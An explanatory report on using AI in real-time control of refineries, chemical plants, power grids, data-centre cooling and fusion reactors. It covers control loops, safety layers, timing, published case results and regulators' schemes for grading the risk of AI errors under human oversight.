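# AI in real-time plant control: timing, errors, fallback and human override

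## How plants are controlled and where AI enters

Refineries, chemical works, power stations and nuclear reactors run largely under automatic control. Instruments measure temperature, pressure, flow and level, and computers adjust valves, pumps and heaters to keep those quantities close to the values operators have chosen. Engineers added artificial intelligence to these systems gradually. In the 1990s, researchers at the Halden Project, a nuclear research programme in Norway, used an early form of machine learning to check whether instruments were reading correctly. Engineers now also use AI to warn of faults, advise operators and, in some plants, move the controls directly.

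Much of this work happens in real time, with the AI using live plant data and having to produce its output within a time limit set by the process. A fast system can correct a deviation while it is still small, but it can also send a wrong command before anyone has checked it. How serious a wrong command is depends on where the AI is used in the plant's control system and what safeguards are in place to prevent an accident.

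### A loop that holds a tank level

Liquid flows into a tank at a varying rate and leaves through a valve on the outlet. The operator wants the level at two metres. A sensor measures the level, a controller compares the measurement with the target (the set point), and an actuator, here the motor on the valve, opens or closes the outlet. The level changes and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this a closed loop because the output feeds back into the input. The 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* from NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes closed-loop control from open-loop control, where fixed settings determine the output, and from manual mode, where people do everything.

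The usual controller for such a job is a PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative). Its command to the valve at time t is

u(t) = Kp · e(t) + Ki · ∫ e(t) dt + Kd · de(t)/dt

where e is the error, here the measured level minus the set point. The first term opens the valve in proportion to the present error. The integral adds up past error, so a level that sits slightly too high keeps opening the valve until the error disappears. The derivative responds to how fast the level is moving. An engineer tunes the three constants, and that one line then describes everything the controller does, which makes it easy to test. It also makes it a poor fit for some processes.

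Control loops can be nested. A slower controller may compute the set point for a faster one beneath it, so changing one number near the top can move many valves below. Together these loops form the ordinary control system, the conventional automation that keeps the process at its operating point. Andreas Bye's *AI and Operational Boundaries* (2026), a Halden Project paper, uses "control loop" more broadly, for all the functions that directly influence the state of the plant in real time, including human operators. This report uses the term in that wider sense from here on.

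### The layers around the loop

Suppose the outlet valve sticks shut. The controller keeps commanding it to open, but the level rises. At a set height an alarm sounds, and an operator can stop the inflow by hand. If nobody does, the level reaches a higher mark, where a separate safety system with its own sensor, logic and shut-off valve stops the inflow. If that also fails, the liquid drains through an overflow into a bund, a wall round the tank that holds the spill. A pressurised vessel has a relief valve instead of an overflow. The process safety time is the time from the fault to the hazardous event if nothing intervenes. The alarm, the operator and the safety system must all act within that time.

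A demand is any occasion when the safety system has to act. Most safety systems act by tripping, which means shutting something down when a measurement crosses a preset limit. They may also contain interlocks, which block dangerous commands from either the operator or the control system.

HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace-safety regulator, limits the reliability that a plant's owner may claim for these layers. For an ordinary control system, the owner can claim a rate no lower than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in eleven years of continuous running. An operator responding to an alarm typically fails one time in ten, or one time in a hundred at best, with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training.

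Multiplying these figures shows how the accident rate depends on each layer. With a control failure every eleven years and an operator who misses one alarm in ten, the safety system is needed about once in 114 years. If it fails one time in a thousand (an assumed figure, for illustration), an accident occurs about once in 114,000 years. Replacing the controller with an AI that fails dangerously ten times as often would make accidents ten times as frequent, even if nothing else in the plant changed. The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. If the AI, the alarm and the trip all read the same level sensor, a fault in that sensor can make all three fail.

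HSE treats a control system failure as part of what starts an accident and gives the control system no credit for preventing one. This makes it somewhat harder to present AI control as a safety improvement. The AI's failures count against the plant, while its skill at keeping the process steady counts only to the extent that the owner can show fewer dangerous failures, and only down to the 10⁻⁵ limit.

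### What "real time" means

A real-time system has to deliver its output by a deadline, and a late output is a failure even if it is correct. A deadline is hard if a single late output can let the plant cross a limit, as with a trip signal. Missing a soft deadline reduces efficiency or product quality, which is acceptable occasionally. An optimiser that proposes a better furnace temperature every ten minutes has a soft deadline.

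Control timescales range from microseconds to minutes. Controllers that switch power-electronic converters work in microseconds. Grid operators use phasor measurement units, which sample the voltage and current on a line 30 to 60 times a second. NIST gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes for industrial control loops, and in its example of a control centre for widely scattered equipment, the centre polls field devices every 5 or 60 seconds. NIST asks designers to state the units of real time explicitly because they depend heavily on the application. A buyer therefore learns very little from the term "real-time AI" unless the supplier specifies the timing in numbers.

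That number has to cover the whole latency, which is the delay from a change in the plant to the response, including sensing, data transport, computation and actuation. People cannot reliably meet the shortest deadlines, which is one reason plants use automatic control. An AI in a distant data centre may not meet them either.

### Learned controllers, anomaly detectors and language models

A learned controller replaces the PID formula with a function that a computer has either fitted to data or found by trial and error, usually in a simulator. The trial-and-error method is called reinforcement learning. Bye describes a learned controller that held the level of a tank in a chemical plant where a PID controller could not. He writes that, once trained, it "worked perfectly", but he gives no failure rate.

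Engineers train anomaly detectors on records of normal operation. The detectors flag sensor readings that depart from the pattern, but they send no commands to the plant. *Application of artificial intelligence technologies and machine learning for nuclear power plants* (Håkansson and Blackett, 2025), a review for the Swedish nuclear regulator, lists early detection of equipment failure among the main uses of machine learning in the industry.

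Large language models take questions in ordinary language and produce text. In a plant, they search documents, summarise event reports and may suggest the cause of a burst of alarms. Software agents built around such models can also take actions of their own.

Bye thinks regulators will have to treat machine-learning algorithms differently from language models. Engineers can validate, to a certain extent, that a machine-learning algorithm always gives the same output for the same input, and can then handle it much like other software. A language model, however, may fabricate an answer. Its developers may be pleased with 94% correct answers, whereas nuclear process control calls for failure rates of around one in a million.

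A repeatable learned controller can still give the same wrong command every time. Repeatability means that test results still hold after installation, but only for the inputs the engineers tested.

### Where the AI can sit

Bye starts from the innermost loop and works outwards. AI can replace a single controller, as in the chemical tank. He considers this acceptable in principle if the designers confine the AI, with few inputs, few outputs and a separate safety system to handle the consequences when it fails. Confinement makes testing feasible, because engineers can test most of the situations that a controller will face if it only reads one level and moves one valve.

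AI can also assist the operator by working between the plant and the control-room displays. It might filter alarms during a disturbance, when hundreds can arrive together, propose a diagnosis, or guide the crew through a procedure. Some of the difficulties with this use are human, because operators may trust a system that is often wrong or ignore one that is right.

In a third position, the AI bypasses the control room and runs the plant itself, and operators at most interrupt it. Bye can imagine this where the worst accident would do little harm, for example in a reactor on the moon or deep underground in a remote place. He expects ordinary plants to keep needing human oversight. Even without AI, automation of this kind is at an early stage in American reactors. Patel (2026) reports in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* that an experiment by Purdue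 University engineers was the first in the US to adjust a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time.

Some AI is used offline, outside the control loop, to plan maintenance, design equipment and review past events. The engineers who use it have time to check the results and don't have to catch mistakes within seconds. Mistakes can still reach the plant, since a bad maintenance decision or a wrong design assumption may leave a hidden weakness that surfaces years later.

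*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) sorts AI uses differently, by the Purdue model, a standard way of dividing a plant's computers and networks into levels. Nine security agencies from seven countries produced the document, with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) as lead publisher.

| Purdue level | Equipment | Examples of AI use |
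|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Data for training models and spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers (rugged computers that run control programs) | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing or holding a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Control systems and operator displays for one process | Early warning of equipment faults |
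| 3: site-wide supervision | Archives of plant data, production management | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Company IT | Language models and agents for workflow; analysis of exported plant data |

Predictive machine learning typically appears at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5. The levels are useful for deciding which network connections to allow, but they are not enough to judge how dangerous a given AI is, because a model at level 3 might print a weekly maintenance list or rewrite set points every minute.

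### Advisory and active AI

The more useful distinction here is between advisory AI, which affects the plant only if a person acts on its output, and active AI, which directly changes a set point, valve or other control. CISA and its partners urge caution with active systems because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They advise owners to limit active control without a human in the loop and to make sure the process can revert to conventional automation or manual control.

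Some systems are hard to classify. An alarm filter counts as advisory because it moves no valve, but if it hides a critical alarm, the operator has nothing to act on and the plant loses a layer of protection that nobody decided to remove. Bye proposes a safer version, an additional aid that operators would use alongside their own reading of the alarms.

HSE makes the same division in its guidance. It describes expert systems, an older kind of AI, as normally a support tool for operators. It regards any "deductive or learning system" in direct control as novel and asks for an adequate risk assessment.

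### Why the safety system is the hardest place for AI

The other layers can tolerate an imperfect AI because the safety system can act if they fail. If the safety system itself fails, only physical protection such as relief valves and bunds remains. Engineers therefore keep it separate from the ordinary control system and favour simple technology. Bye lists the traditional means of assurance as diversity (using different technologies for the same job, so that one flaw does not disable both), analogue backup and formal methods (mathematical proofs that a design meets its specification). The nuclear industry has been wary of even conventional digital equipment in this role, and Bye concludes that the field does not seem ready for AI.

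Demands are also rare, so a plant has few real examples on which to train or test a model.

A group of control-system suppliers disagrees. They drew a "bright line" in *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing that the International Society of Automation published but that is not its official position. They would bar generative AI, including language models, from acting autonomously in the most critical systems and would keep a human "command broker" to make the decision. They treat machine learning as deterministic and testable, and they accept it acting on its own in equally critical systems, even advanced safety systems.

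Their case is weaker than Bye's. They describe machine learning that can adjust itself as it runs, so after each adjustment the system differs slightly from the one that was tested. They also say that some engineers put the limit for formal proof at about 20,000 lines of code, which conventional control software had already passed by the early 2010s. Elsewhere in the briefing they say that AI in safety-related nuclear applications "should be restricted", which is hard to reconcile with their own table. There is no such dispute about language models. CISA and its partners write that these "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions.

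Bye does allow one possibility, that AI might work in parallel with a conventional safety system, provided the safety claim rests entirely on the conventional part.

### When an offline tool joins the loop

Most American nuclear plants are now encountering AI in the form of a language-model assistant. Atomic Canyon, a Californian company, launched its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) in August 2026. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and other industry bodies helped develop it, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026). Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), quoting *IEEE Spectrum*, reports that nearly all 94 US reactors were offered AI for their operations this year and that most accepted. Such tools have decades of operating experience, technical research and regulatory guidance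 to search, as Patel (2026) notes in *What Does Fleetwide AI Actually Mean for the U.S. Nuclear Industry?*.

An engineer who uses an AI assistant to look up past pump failures is working offline. If an operator asks the same assistant what to do about a pump that is failing now, and follows the answer, the assistant becomes advisory AI inside the control loop, even though nobody has changed the software or connected it to a valve. Bye argues that regulators should then treat it like any other control-room advisory system. He applies the same argument to remote expert centres whose staff can change the process online.

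The suppliers' briefing contains an invented case of the same kind, set on an electricity grid. An operator called Jim relies on a day-ahead forecast of how much power an electric-vehicle charging station can draw, and on an AI assistant that advises him to set the station's limits to match. The forecast is wrong, so the station overloads its supply line and the line disconnects. Jim approves every step, but neither he nor the software compares the limits with live grid measurements before the chargers start drawing power.

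## Deciding whether real-time AI is worth having

A live check would have caught the bad forecast that misled Jim, even without AI, because a few lines of conventional code can compare a charging limit with a grid measurement. An owner considering real-time AI should therefore ask what it adds over the same model used offline and over a conventional controller that already runs live. Published results are often less useful than they seem, because many compare the AI with manual control or with the plant's past performance.

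### What live operation gains

Speed matters most where a deviation feeds on itself. If it grows in proportion to its own size, then after a time t it has become

x(t) = x₀ · e^(γt)

where x₀ is the starting deviation and γ the growth rate. Tokamaks are an extreme case. These are ring-shaped machines for fusion research that hold a very hot gas, a plasma, in place with magnetic coils. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, stabilised a tall, narrow plasma whose vertical drift had a growth rate of about 1,400 per second. Left alone, such a drift grows by 15% in a tenth of a millisecond and fourfold in a millisecond. Conventional controllers can act at that speed too, though, so speed by itself is not a reason to choose AI over them.

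AI has more to add when the early signs of trouble are spread over many measurements. At TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery in Texas, a pilot advisory system forecasts dips in steam pressure at the delayed coking unit, which heats heavy oil residue until it breaks down into lighter products and solid coke. Its supplier, Honeywell (2025), reports that it forecast five events an average of 12 minutes before the alarm. The target was 10 to 15 minutes, and operators used the time to shed non-critical loads, according to Control Global's *Honeywell's predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies*. These results are preliminary, and their value depends on how many dips the system missed and how many of its warnings were false, because a system that gave a warning every ten minutes would also have caught all five events.

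Simple controllers have most trouble with coordination. A PID controller corrects one measurement with one actuator, but in a large building's chiller plant the most efficient setting for one machine depends on all the others. Cooling towers use power to cool the water that carries heat away from the chillers, and the chillers need less power when that water is colder. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports that the AI sometimes ran the towers harder than the existing rules did, which reduced total power use. An engineer could write that into a rule once somebody had noticed it, but the AI was choosing twelve settings at once, and the best combination changed with the weather and the load.

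### A column that operators ran by hand

The best-documented case of active AI in a chemical plant is at Yokkaichi in Japan. ENEOS Materials, which was part of JSR Corporation until 2022, uses a distillation column there to purify butadiene for synthetic rubber. The liquid level must stay steady to protect quality, and the column should run on as much waste heat as possible instead of fresh steam. Rain or a sudden change in air temperature upsets the balance.

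Operators at an ENEOS chemical plant moved two valves by hand about every 15 minutes because PID control could not do the job, and neither could advanced process control (APC), which uses a mathematical model of the process to adjust the set points of PID loops. ENEOS engineer Yoshiro Sakura explained this in a 2026 talk covered in Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

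Yokogawa, the supplier of the plant's control system, trained a reinforcement-learning controller on a simulator of the plant. For six months the AI only recommended valve settings, and operators typed in the ones they accepted. It then controlled the valves directly, within rule-based limits and with the existing alarms and interlocks still active. Yokogawa (2022) reports that it ran for 35 consecutive days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, and that all the product it made was fit for sale. After almost a year, during which outside temperatures varied by about 40°C, Yokogawa (2023) reported that the controller used 40% less steam than manual control. According to Sakura, the controller has now run for more than four years without problems caused by the model.

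The four years are the strongest part of this evidence, because few AI controllers have a public record that long. The 40% is a share of the steam that operators previously used to hold the level, not of the plant's total consumption. It comes from a before-and-after comparison, and every figure comes from the supplier or its customer. Yokogawa also sponsored the coverage of Sakura's talk. Because the comparison is with people who adjusted valves every 15 minutes, it also credits the AI with whatever any automatic controller would have saved. This matters less here than elsewhere, since the plant had already tried the usual automatic controllers without success.

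The record also covers more than one version of the controller. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes a revised, more stable model that went into service in April 2022 after a maintenance shutdown. The 35-day test used the earlier model. The revised model holds the level to within 5% of the target, and the operators would like 2%.

Yokogawa has since installed several such controllers at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. They now run the unit that removes acidic gases from natural gas with an amine solution, which steam then cleans for reuse. The plant's existing control system provides the safety functions. Yokogawa (2025) reports 10% to 15% lower amine and steam use and around 5% lower power use, but doesn't state the baseline or the period. It describes these results as initial, and a detailed evaluation is still under way. Fadhili shows that the method can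 work on more than one column, but it gives another buyer little basis for predicting savings.

### Cooling plants and a fairer baseline

Within two years, Google's data centres went from using AI to advise operators on cooling to letting it control the cooling directly. In 2016 the company reported that a neural network's recommendations had cut its cooling energy by 40%. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics later faulted this claim for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. Operators complained that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system that replaced the recommendations. Every five minutes, a cloud-based AI read thousands of sensors and sent back new settings, which the local control system checked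 against its own limits before applying them. Operators could return to the conventional rules at any time.

Gamble and Gao, who worked on the system, report a saving of 12% at launch and around 30% nine months later, compared with the same cooling systems before AI control. They measured power per unit of cooling delivered, which corrects for how much cooling the servers needed but not for a mild winter or a new pump. It is also unclear whether the system used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) leaves it out of its confirmed cases because it may have used predictive control, in which a model forecasts the effect of each setting and an optimiser picks the best.

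Luo and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane, designed a much better comparison for two commercial chiller plants. The AI and Trane's rule-based controller ran the plants on alternate days for three months. The team discarded data from the first two hours after each switch, to keep one controller's effects out of the other's results, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. Trane's engineers had tuned the rule-based controller beforehand, which made it a stronger baseline than the average plant's controller. The AI issued commands every five minutes, and the building's own system could alter unsafe ones before passing them on.

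The AI used 9% less energy than rule-based control on a university campus and 13% less in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. It kept temperatures and flows within their limits about as often as the rules did. The developers reported this result too, but the AI and the rules ran on alternating days, so the effect of a mild season or a new machine is much less likely to be mistaken for a benefit of AI.

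The reported saving falls from 40% to 30% to around 10% as the comparison becomes stricter. The plants also differ, so the stricter comparison may not explain the whole drop, but a buyer would be wise to plan with the lowest figure. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* also cites savings of 14% to 21% from a learned controller in a working data centre.

Heavily loaded plants may save less than the average. Luo and colleagues' AI saved most in cool weather and at light load, and least when the equipment was running near full capacity. They attribute this to a plant having few choices left to optimise when every machine is working hard.

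### Learned control of fusion plasma

Fusion experiments test learned controllers at speeds that no chemical plant needs. Degrave and colleagues trained a neural network in a simulator and then ran it, without further tuning, on TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. The network read the magnetic sensors and commanded all 19 control coils 10,000 times a second. In a basic test lasting just under a second, the edge of the plasma was typically 0.75 cm from its target, well within the team's 2 cm goal. A conventional controller had formed the plasma and held it steady until the network took over.

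Degrave and colleagues say that conventional controllers are usually effective at this job. The AI saves engineering work, because researchers who want a new plasma shape can change the stated goal instead of redesigning a set of interacting controllers. The team used the AI to hold two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds. They think existing methods could probably have done the same, but with much more effort.

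*Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that issued a command every 250 microseconds at DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego. It works from raw sensor signals and skips the usual step of calculating the plasma's shape. The later versions kept the shape within about 1.5 cm of the target and the centre within 1 cm. When an earlier version met more heating than it had trained on, it held the centre in place but let the outer edge move much closer to the wall. The team limited the risk by switching to the controller partway through a discharge (a single run of the machine), and could leave a faster conventional stabiliser running alongside it.

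Both of those results come from real machines, whereas *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) reports tests done only in simulation. One controller had to start up 1,024 different plasmas in a model of EAST, a Chinese tokamak. It reached the intended magnetic configuration in 86% of cases and held it to the end of the 1.2-second run in 58%. For the highest target currents, it held the configuration to the end in only 28% of cases, though according to the paper many of those targets were probably beyond what the machine could physically do. The controller is intended for planning experiments offline, and 58% is a reasonable score for that. It is weak evidence of reliability on hardware, because any error in the simulator affects both the training and the test.

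Fusion experiments are good evidence that a learned controller can be fast and coordinate many actuators. But their discharges last seconds and a chemical plant runs for months, so the experiments are poor evidence that a controller would keep working that long.

### Grid control rooms

Grid operators have a strong motive to adopt AI but little measured benefit to report so far. CIGRE, the international association of power-system engineers, set up a working group on the subject in 2022 and lists data overload and the growing mental load on operators among the problems AI might ease. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, begins its white paper on real-time operations with the grid's increasing complexity, according to the American Public Power Association.

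The most detailed account of actual use is ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). ERCOT manages the grid that carries 90% of the electricity used in Texas. It has two advisory machine-learning tools that forecast how much charge the grid's batteries hold and how much power large flexible consumers will draw. Both update hourly, and the shortest forecast covers the next two hours in five-minute steps.

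A third tool, still in development, looks for errors in the data that ERCOT's software uses to dispatch generators and set prices every few minutes. ERCOT now checks this data with fixed rules, and some errors have gone unnoticed for more than six months. Early results suggest that machine learning finds the cause of an error faster, but ERCOT gives no figures.

ERCOT's other ideas are further off. Before it relies on a dispatch plan, it has to check that the grid would survive the loss of a line or a generator. The calculation is so slow that staff must limit how many cases they study in real time, and machine learning might let them study more. Language models might suggest which customers to disconnect in an emergency. ERCOT calls its assessment of possible uses preliminary. It also lists obstacles such as incomplete data, few staff with machine-learning experience and security rules that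 restrict cloud computing.

### Trading safety margin for output

Steadier control lets an owner choose between more safety and more production. Suppose a vessel must stay below 100°C, and its temperature varies around the set point with a standard deviation of 2°C. An engineer who wants to stay three standard deviations below the limit chooses a set point of 94°C. If a better controller halves the standard deviation to 1°C, the owner can keep the set point at 94°C and cross the limit far less often, or raise it to 97°C, still three standard deviations below the limit, and get more output from the hotter process.

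Moving to 97°C does not change the chance of crossing the limit in normal running, but it shrinks the gap to the limit from six degrees to three. If a fault heats the vessel by one degree a minute, the operators have three minutes to respond instead of six.

The new set point is also safe only while the AI keeps working. If the old controller takes over at 97°C, the standard deviation of the temperature returns to 2°C, and the set point is only 1.5 standard deviations below the limit. If the variation is normally distributed, the share of time spent above the limit rises about fiftyfold, from about 0.13% to 6.7%. A fallback to the old controller therefore has to restore the old set point as well.

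Plants made this trade long before AI. Yokogawa (2022) describes the smaller deviations under APC as what allows a process to run closer to its limits. A fusion experiment shows the trade most clearly, because the researchers could set the amount of risk directly. In Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, the danger is a break in the magnetic surfaces that confine the plasma, which can end the discharge violently. Higher pressure gives more fusion power but tends to make the break more likely. The team trained a controller for DIII-D with this reward:

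R = β_N if T < k, and R = k − T otherwise

Here β_N is the normalised plasma pressure, T is the predicted likelihood of the instability 25 milliseconds ahead, and k is the highest likelihood the researchers will accept. The reward rises with pressure while T is below k and turns negative when T exceeds k. The AI set the total heating power and the plasma's shape, and the machine's existing control system worked out the individual commands.

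Under conventional control with a pressure target of 2.3, the instability appeared after 2.6 seconds and the plasma collapsed half a second later. A conventional run at 1.7 stayed stable. With k at 0.5, the AI kept the plasma going to the planned end and produced more pressure over the whole run than the conventional run at 1.7. With k at 0.7, it also reached the end, but pushed the pressure up early and then stayed at a predicted risk of about 0.7.

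Only the most cautious setting, 0.2, failed. The AI held the risk very low for five seconds, and then a large instability developed. The prediction model detected it 300 milliseconds ahead, and the controller tried to cut the heating. But the heating was already at a minimum that engineers had set for another purpose and had not included in the training. One run at each setting is too few to rank them, but the failure shows that a low risk target gives little protection if the controller has already reached the limits of what it can adjust.

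Owners can also accept smaller savings to keep their safety margin. Gamble and Gao confined Google's AI to a narrower operating range than it could have used, even though this reduced the energy savings. They planned to widen the range as the technology matured. When a supplier quotes larger future savings, part of the increase may come from reducing the safety margin.

### When simpler technology is enough

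Sakura's first advice to other plants is to leave PID and APC alone where they already work. A conventional controller is easier to test and explain, and AI often saves work in one place but adds work in another. Unlike conventional predictive control, the system built by Luo and colleagues did not need a detailed physical model of each building. But the team had to express the building managers' requirements as 59 limits on the AI's commands and 24 on the resulting measurements. The managers had never had to state their limits so exactly, and some combinations of limits left the AI with no permitted command. The team also retrained the model every day and had to deal with drifting sensors and with chillers whose performance changed as they fouled and after each cleaning.

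Better conventional methods may also capture much of the benefit. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* notes that classical gradient-based optimisation, which improves the settings step by step using a physical model, is transparent, gives the same answer every time and suits cooling systems well. Yet it is notably absent from the research on data-centre cooling. Luo and colleagues' AI beat a set of rules, but that doesn't show that AI would beat a good optimiser. An owner can tune the existing controller first, which is a cheap way to find out some of what can be saved without AI. If tuning delivers six points of a promised ten-point saving, only the remaining four count towards justifying the AI's cost and risk.

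Another option is to use AI to plan the process before it starts. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to the recipe for a batch reactor, the planned sequence of ramps and holds, and leaves ordinary PID controllers to follow it. The results come from a simulated polymerisation reactor. In *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) tried something similar on a real fusion machine, working on planned trajectories for safely ending a plasma. Engineers can inspect a recipe or trajectory before it is used, and no AI has to meet a deadline while the plant is running.

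However, a plan made in advance can't respond to unpredicted changes in weather or feedstock. The Yokkaichi column is the best case for live AI because rain and daily changes in its feed disturb it, and conventional automation had already failed there. According to Control Global, the plant's engineers looked for a process that needed frequent manual intervention, had a clear control objective and useful data, and meaningfully affected stability, quality and energy use. They found one column that qualified.

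## Grading what an AI error can do when it acts at once

When the Yokkaichi controller went from recommending valve settings to applying them itself, operators lost the chance to reject a bad one. The harm from such an error depends on how long it lasts, how far it spreads and what else in the plant can stop it. Regulators and standards bodies have published schemes for grading AI systems on some of these points, but the schemes are coarse, and a plant owner will also need to do some calculations.

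### How live operation enlarges an error

When an AI acts at once, the most obvious loss is the review of its output beforehand. Suppose a reviewer catches nine wrong recommendations in ten. If the AI then acts directly, ten times as many wrong outputs reach the plant, even though the model is the same. *Einsatz und Qualifizierung von Methoden der künstlichen Intelligenz in kerntechnischen Anlagen* (Gebhardt, Mbonjo and Shvab, 2024), a German study of AI in nuclear facilities, warns that the speed and scale of AI can lead to decisions without enough human control, and that operators who have come to rely on the AI may intervene too late.

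A live controller also changes its own next inputs. A maintenance forecast does not alter the pump it describes, but a controller that opens a valve too far must then deal with the level it has caused. If a fraction r of a deviation remains after each control step, the deviation after n steps is

d_n = d₀ · rⁿ

If each step multiplies a deviation by r, about a tenth of it remains after ten steps when r = 0.8, but it grows to 2.6 times its original size when r = 1.1. A learned controller may have r below 1 in the conditions it trained on and above 1 outside them, so one large error can push the plant into a state where the controller's next commands increase the deviation. The controller may also lose control of only part of the process, as happened at DIII-D, where the controller held the plasma's centre but not its edge.

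How far an error spreads depends on how tightly the units are coupled. If a large tank stands between two units, a ten-minute error in the first barely changes the flow into the second. In a plant that saves energy by piping waste heat straight from one unit to another, an error in one can upset both within minutes. Errors can spread even faster in an electricity grid, because when a line drops out, its load moves to the remaining lines immediately.

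An owner may also install one model at many sites. Suppose 20 power stations each lose one hour of output a year to an AI error. If the errors are independent, the lost hours are scattered across the year and the other stations can usually cover the loss. If a faulty software update causes the errors, all 20 stations can lose the same hour, which leaves none to cover for the others even though the average is still one hour per station. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States, notes this potential for common-cause failure when several reactors use the same AI system.

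### Counting wrong outputs

Live systems also make many more decisions. A controller that decides every minute makes 525,600 decisions a year, so if one output in 100,000 is wrong, it produces about 5.3 wrong outputs a year. Engineers who run a tool with the same error rate once a week use it about 10,000 times less often. They would get one wrong output roughly every 1,900 years, and their review may catch it. At the 94% accuracy that Bye mentions for language models, a system deciding every minute would be wrong about 86 times a day.

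These figures measure how often errors occur, not how much harm they do. Feedback often corrects a single bad command before it does harm. At one error in 100,000 commands, the learned controller on the TCV tokamak would have sent a wrong command every ten seconds, but each command lasted only a tenth of a millisecond, too short for the plasma to drift far.

Runs of errors are more dangerous than single errors. For example, a tank's level might rise two centimetres a minute when the outlet valve is shut, with an alarm 20 centimetres above the normal level. One wrong command to shut the valve raises the level by two centimetres before the next command corrects it, but ten in a row set off the alarm. If errors were independent, the chance that any given ten commands were all wrong would be 10⁻⁵⁰, so small that it would never happen in practice.

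Errors in plant control can repeat because their causes persist. A drifting sensor gives the controller wrong readings until somebody recalibrates it. A repeatable controller in an unfamiliar state gives the same wrong output for as long as the state lasts. The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) describes a common cause called data drift, in which live inputs depart from the training data. Seasonal changes, unforeseen operator input or new sensors can cause this drift.

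An average of 5.3 wrong outputs a year could therefore mean about five isolated minutes of error each year, which the tank absorbs easily. It could also mean one 53-minute run every ten years, which would raise the level by more than a metre if nothing else intervened. A buyer needs to know both the average rate and how long the supplier expects a run of errors to last.

How long an error lasts can also reverse the comparison with the offline tool. Suppose the weekly tool sets alarm limits, and a wrong limit that slips through stays in place for five years before anyone finds it. The plant then has a wrong limit for 0.26% of the time, or about 23 hours a year on average. The live controller is wrong for 5.3 minutes a year. By this measure the offline tool is about 260 times worse, and a review that caught nine errors in ten would still leave it 26 times worse. A wrong alarm limit does no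 harm until the process needs the alarm, so the hours are not equally dangerous. Still, an owner who grades AI by speed alone will miss errors of this kind.

### Four regions of risk

The three nuclear regulators grade AI by how significant a failure would be for safety or security and by how much autonomy the AI has. These two axes give four regions.

| | People decide, with help from AI | AI decides, with human supervision at most |
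|---|---|---|
| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | Region three, such as AI that helps to design or maintain safety systems | Region four, such as AI-optimised control and protection algorithms |
| **Failure has minimal or no effect on safety or security** | Region one | Region two |

Regions three and four differ in whether people can verify the AI's output before anyone acts on it. The regulators accept that a person may be technically able to check a region-four output, but not within "a reasonable time limit". For region three they call for a robust verification process, because an unnoticed error could still seriously affect safety. In region four, either the AI has to work properly or more robust systems have to limit the damage when it doesn't.

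The regulators don't quantify "reasonable", and an AI's region depends on the plant as much as on the AI. Suppose an operator needs five minutes to check a proposed cooling setting. If the process allows half an hour, the AI belongs in region three. If the process allows only two minutes, the AI belongs in region four, even if the operator has to approve each setting, because the operator doesn't have time to finish checking it.

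The regulators describe the paper as neither requirements nor guidance, and they do not say how to quantify the risk in each region. It is still used as a starting point. The NRC, the American regulator, wrote on its website in November 2026 that its newer work with France and Germany builds on the same principles. That work concerns software for analysing event reports and other text, so the four regions are still the nearest thing these regulators have to a common scale for AI in plant control.

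### Usage levels A to D

ISO/IEC TR 5469 applies to any industry with safety systems and grades AI by how it relates to the safety system. It offers this scheme as an example classification, and most of the illustrations below do not come from it.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, where it can make decisions automatically | A neural network that decides when to trip |
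| A2 | Part of the safety system, but unable to make its decisions | A diagnostic check on a trip sensor |
| B1 | Used only to develop the safety system; the resulting function can decide automatically | A tool that helps engineers to write trip logic |
| B2 | Used only to develop the safety system; the resulting function cannot decide automatically | A tool that helps to design a fault display |
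| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | AI that raises or lowers the number of demands |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it because of segregation and control of its behaviour | A report-writing tool on an isolated computer |

A second axis sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk enough. Deep-learning models are more likely to fall into class II or III, even when the software libraries they use are class I.

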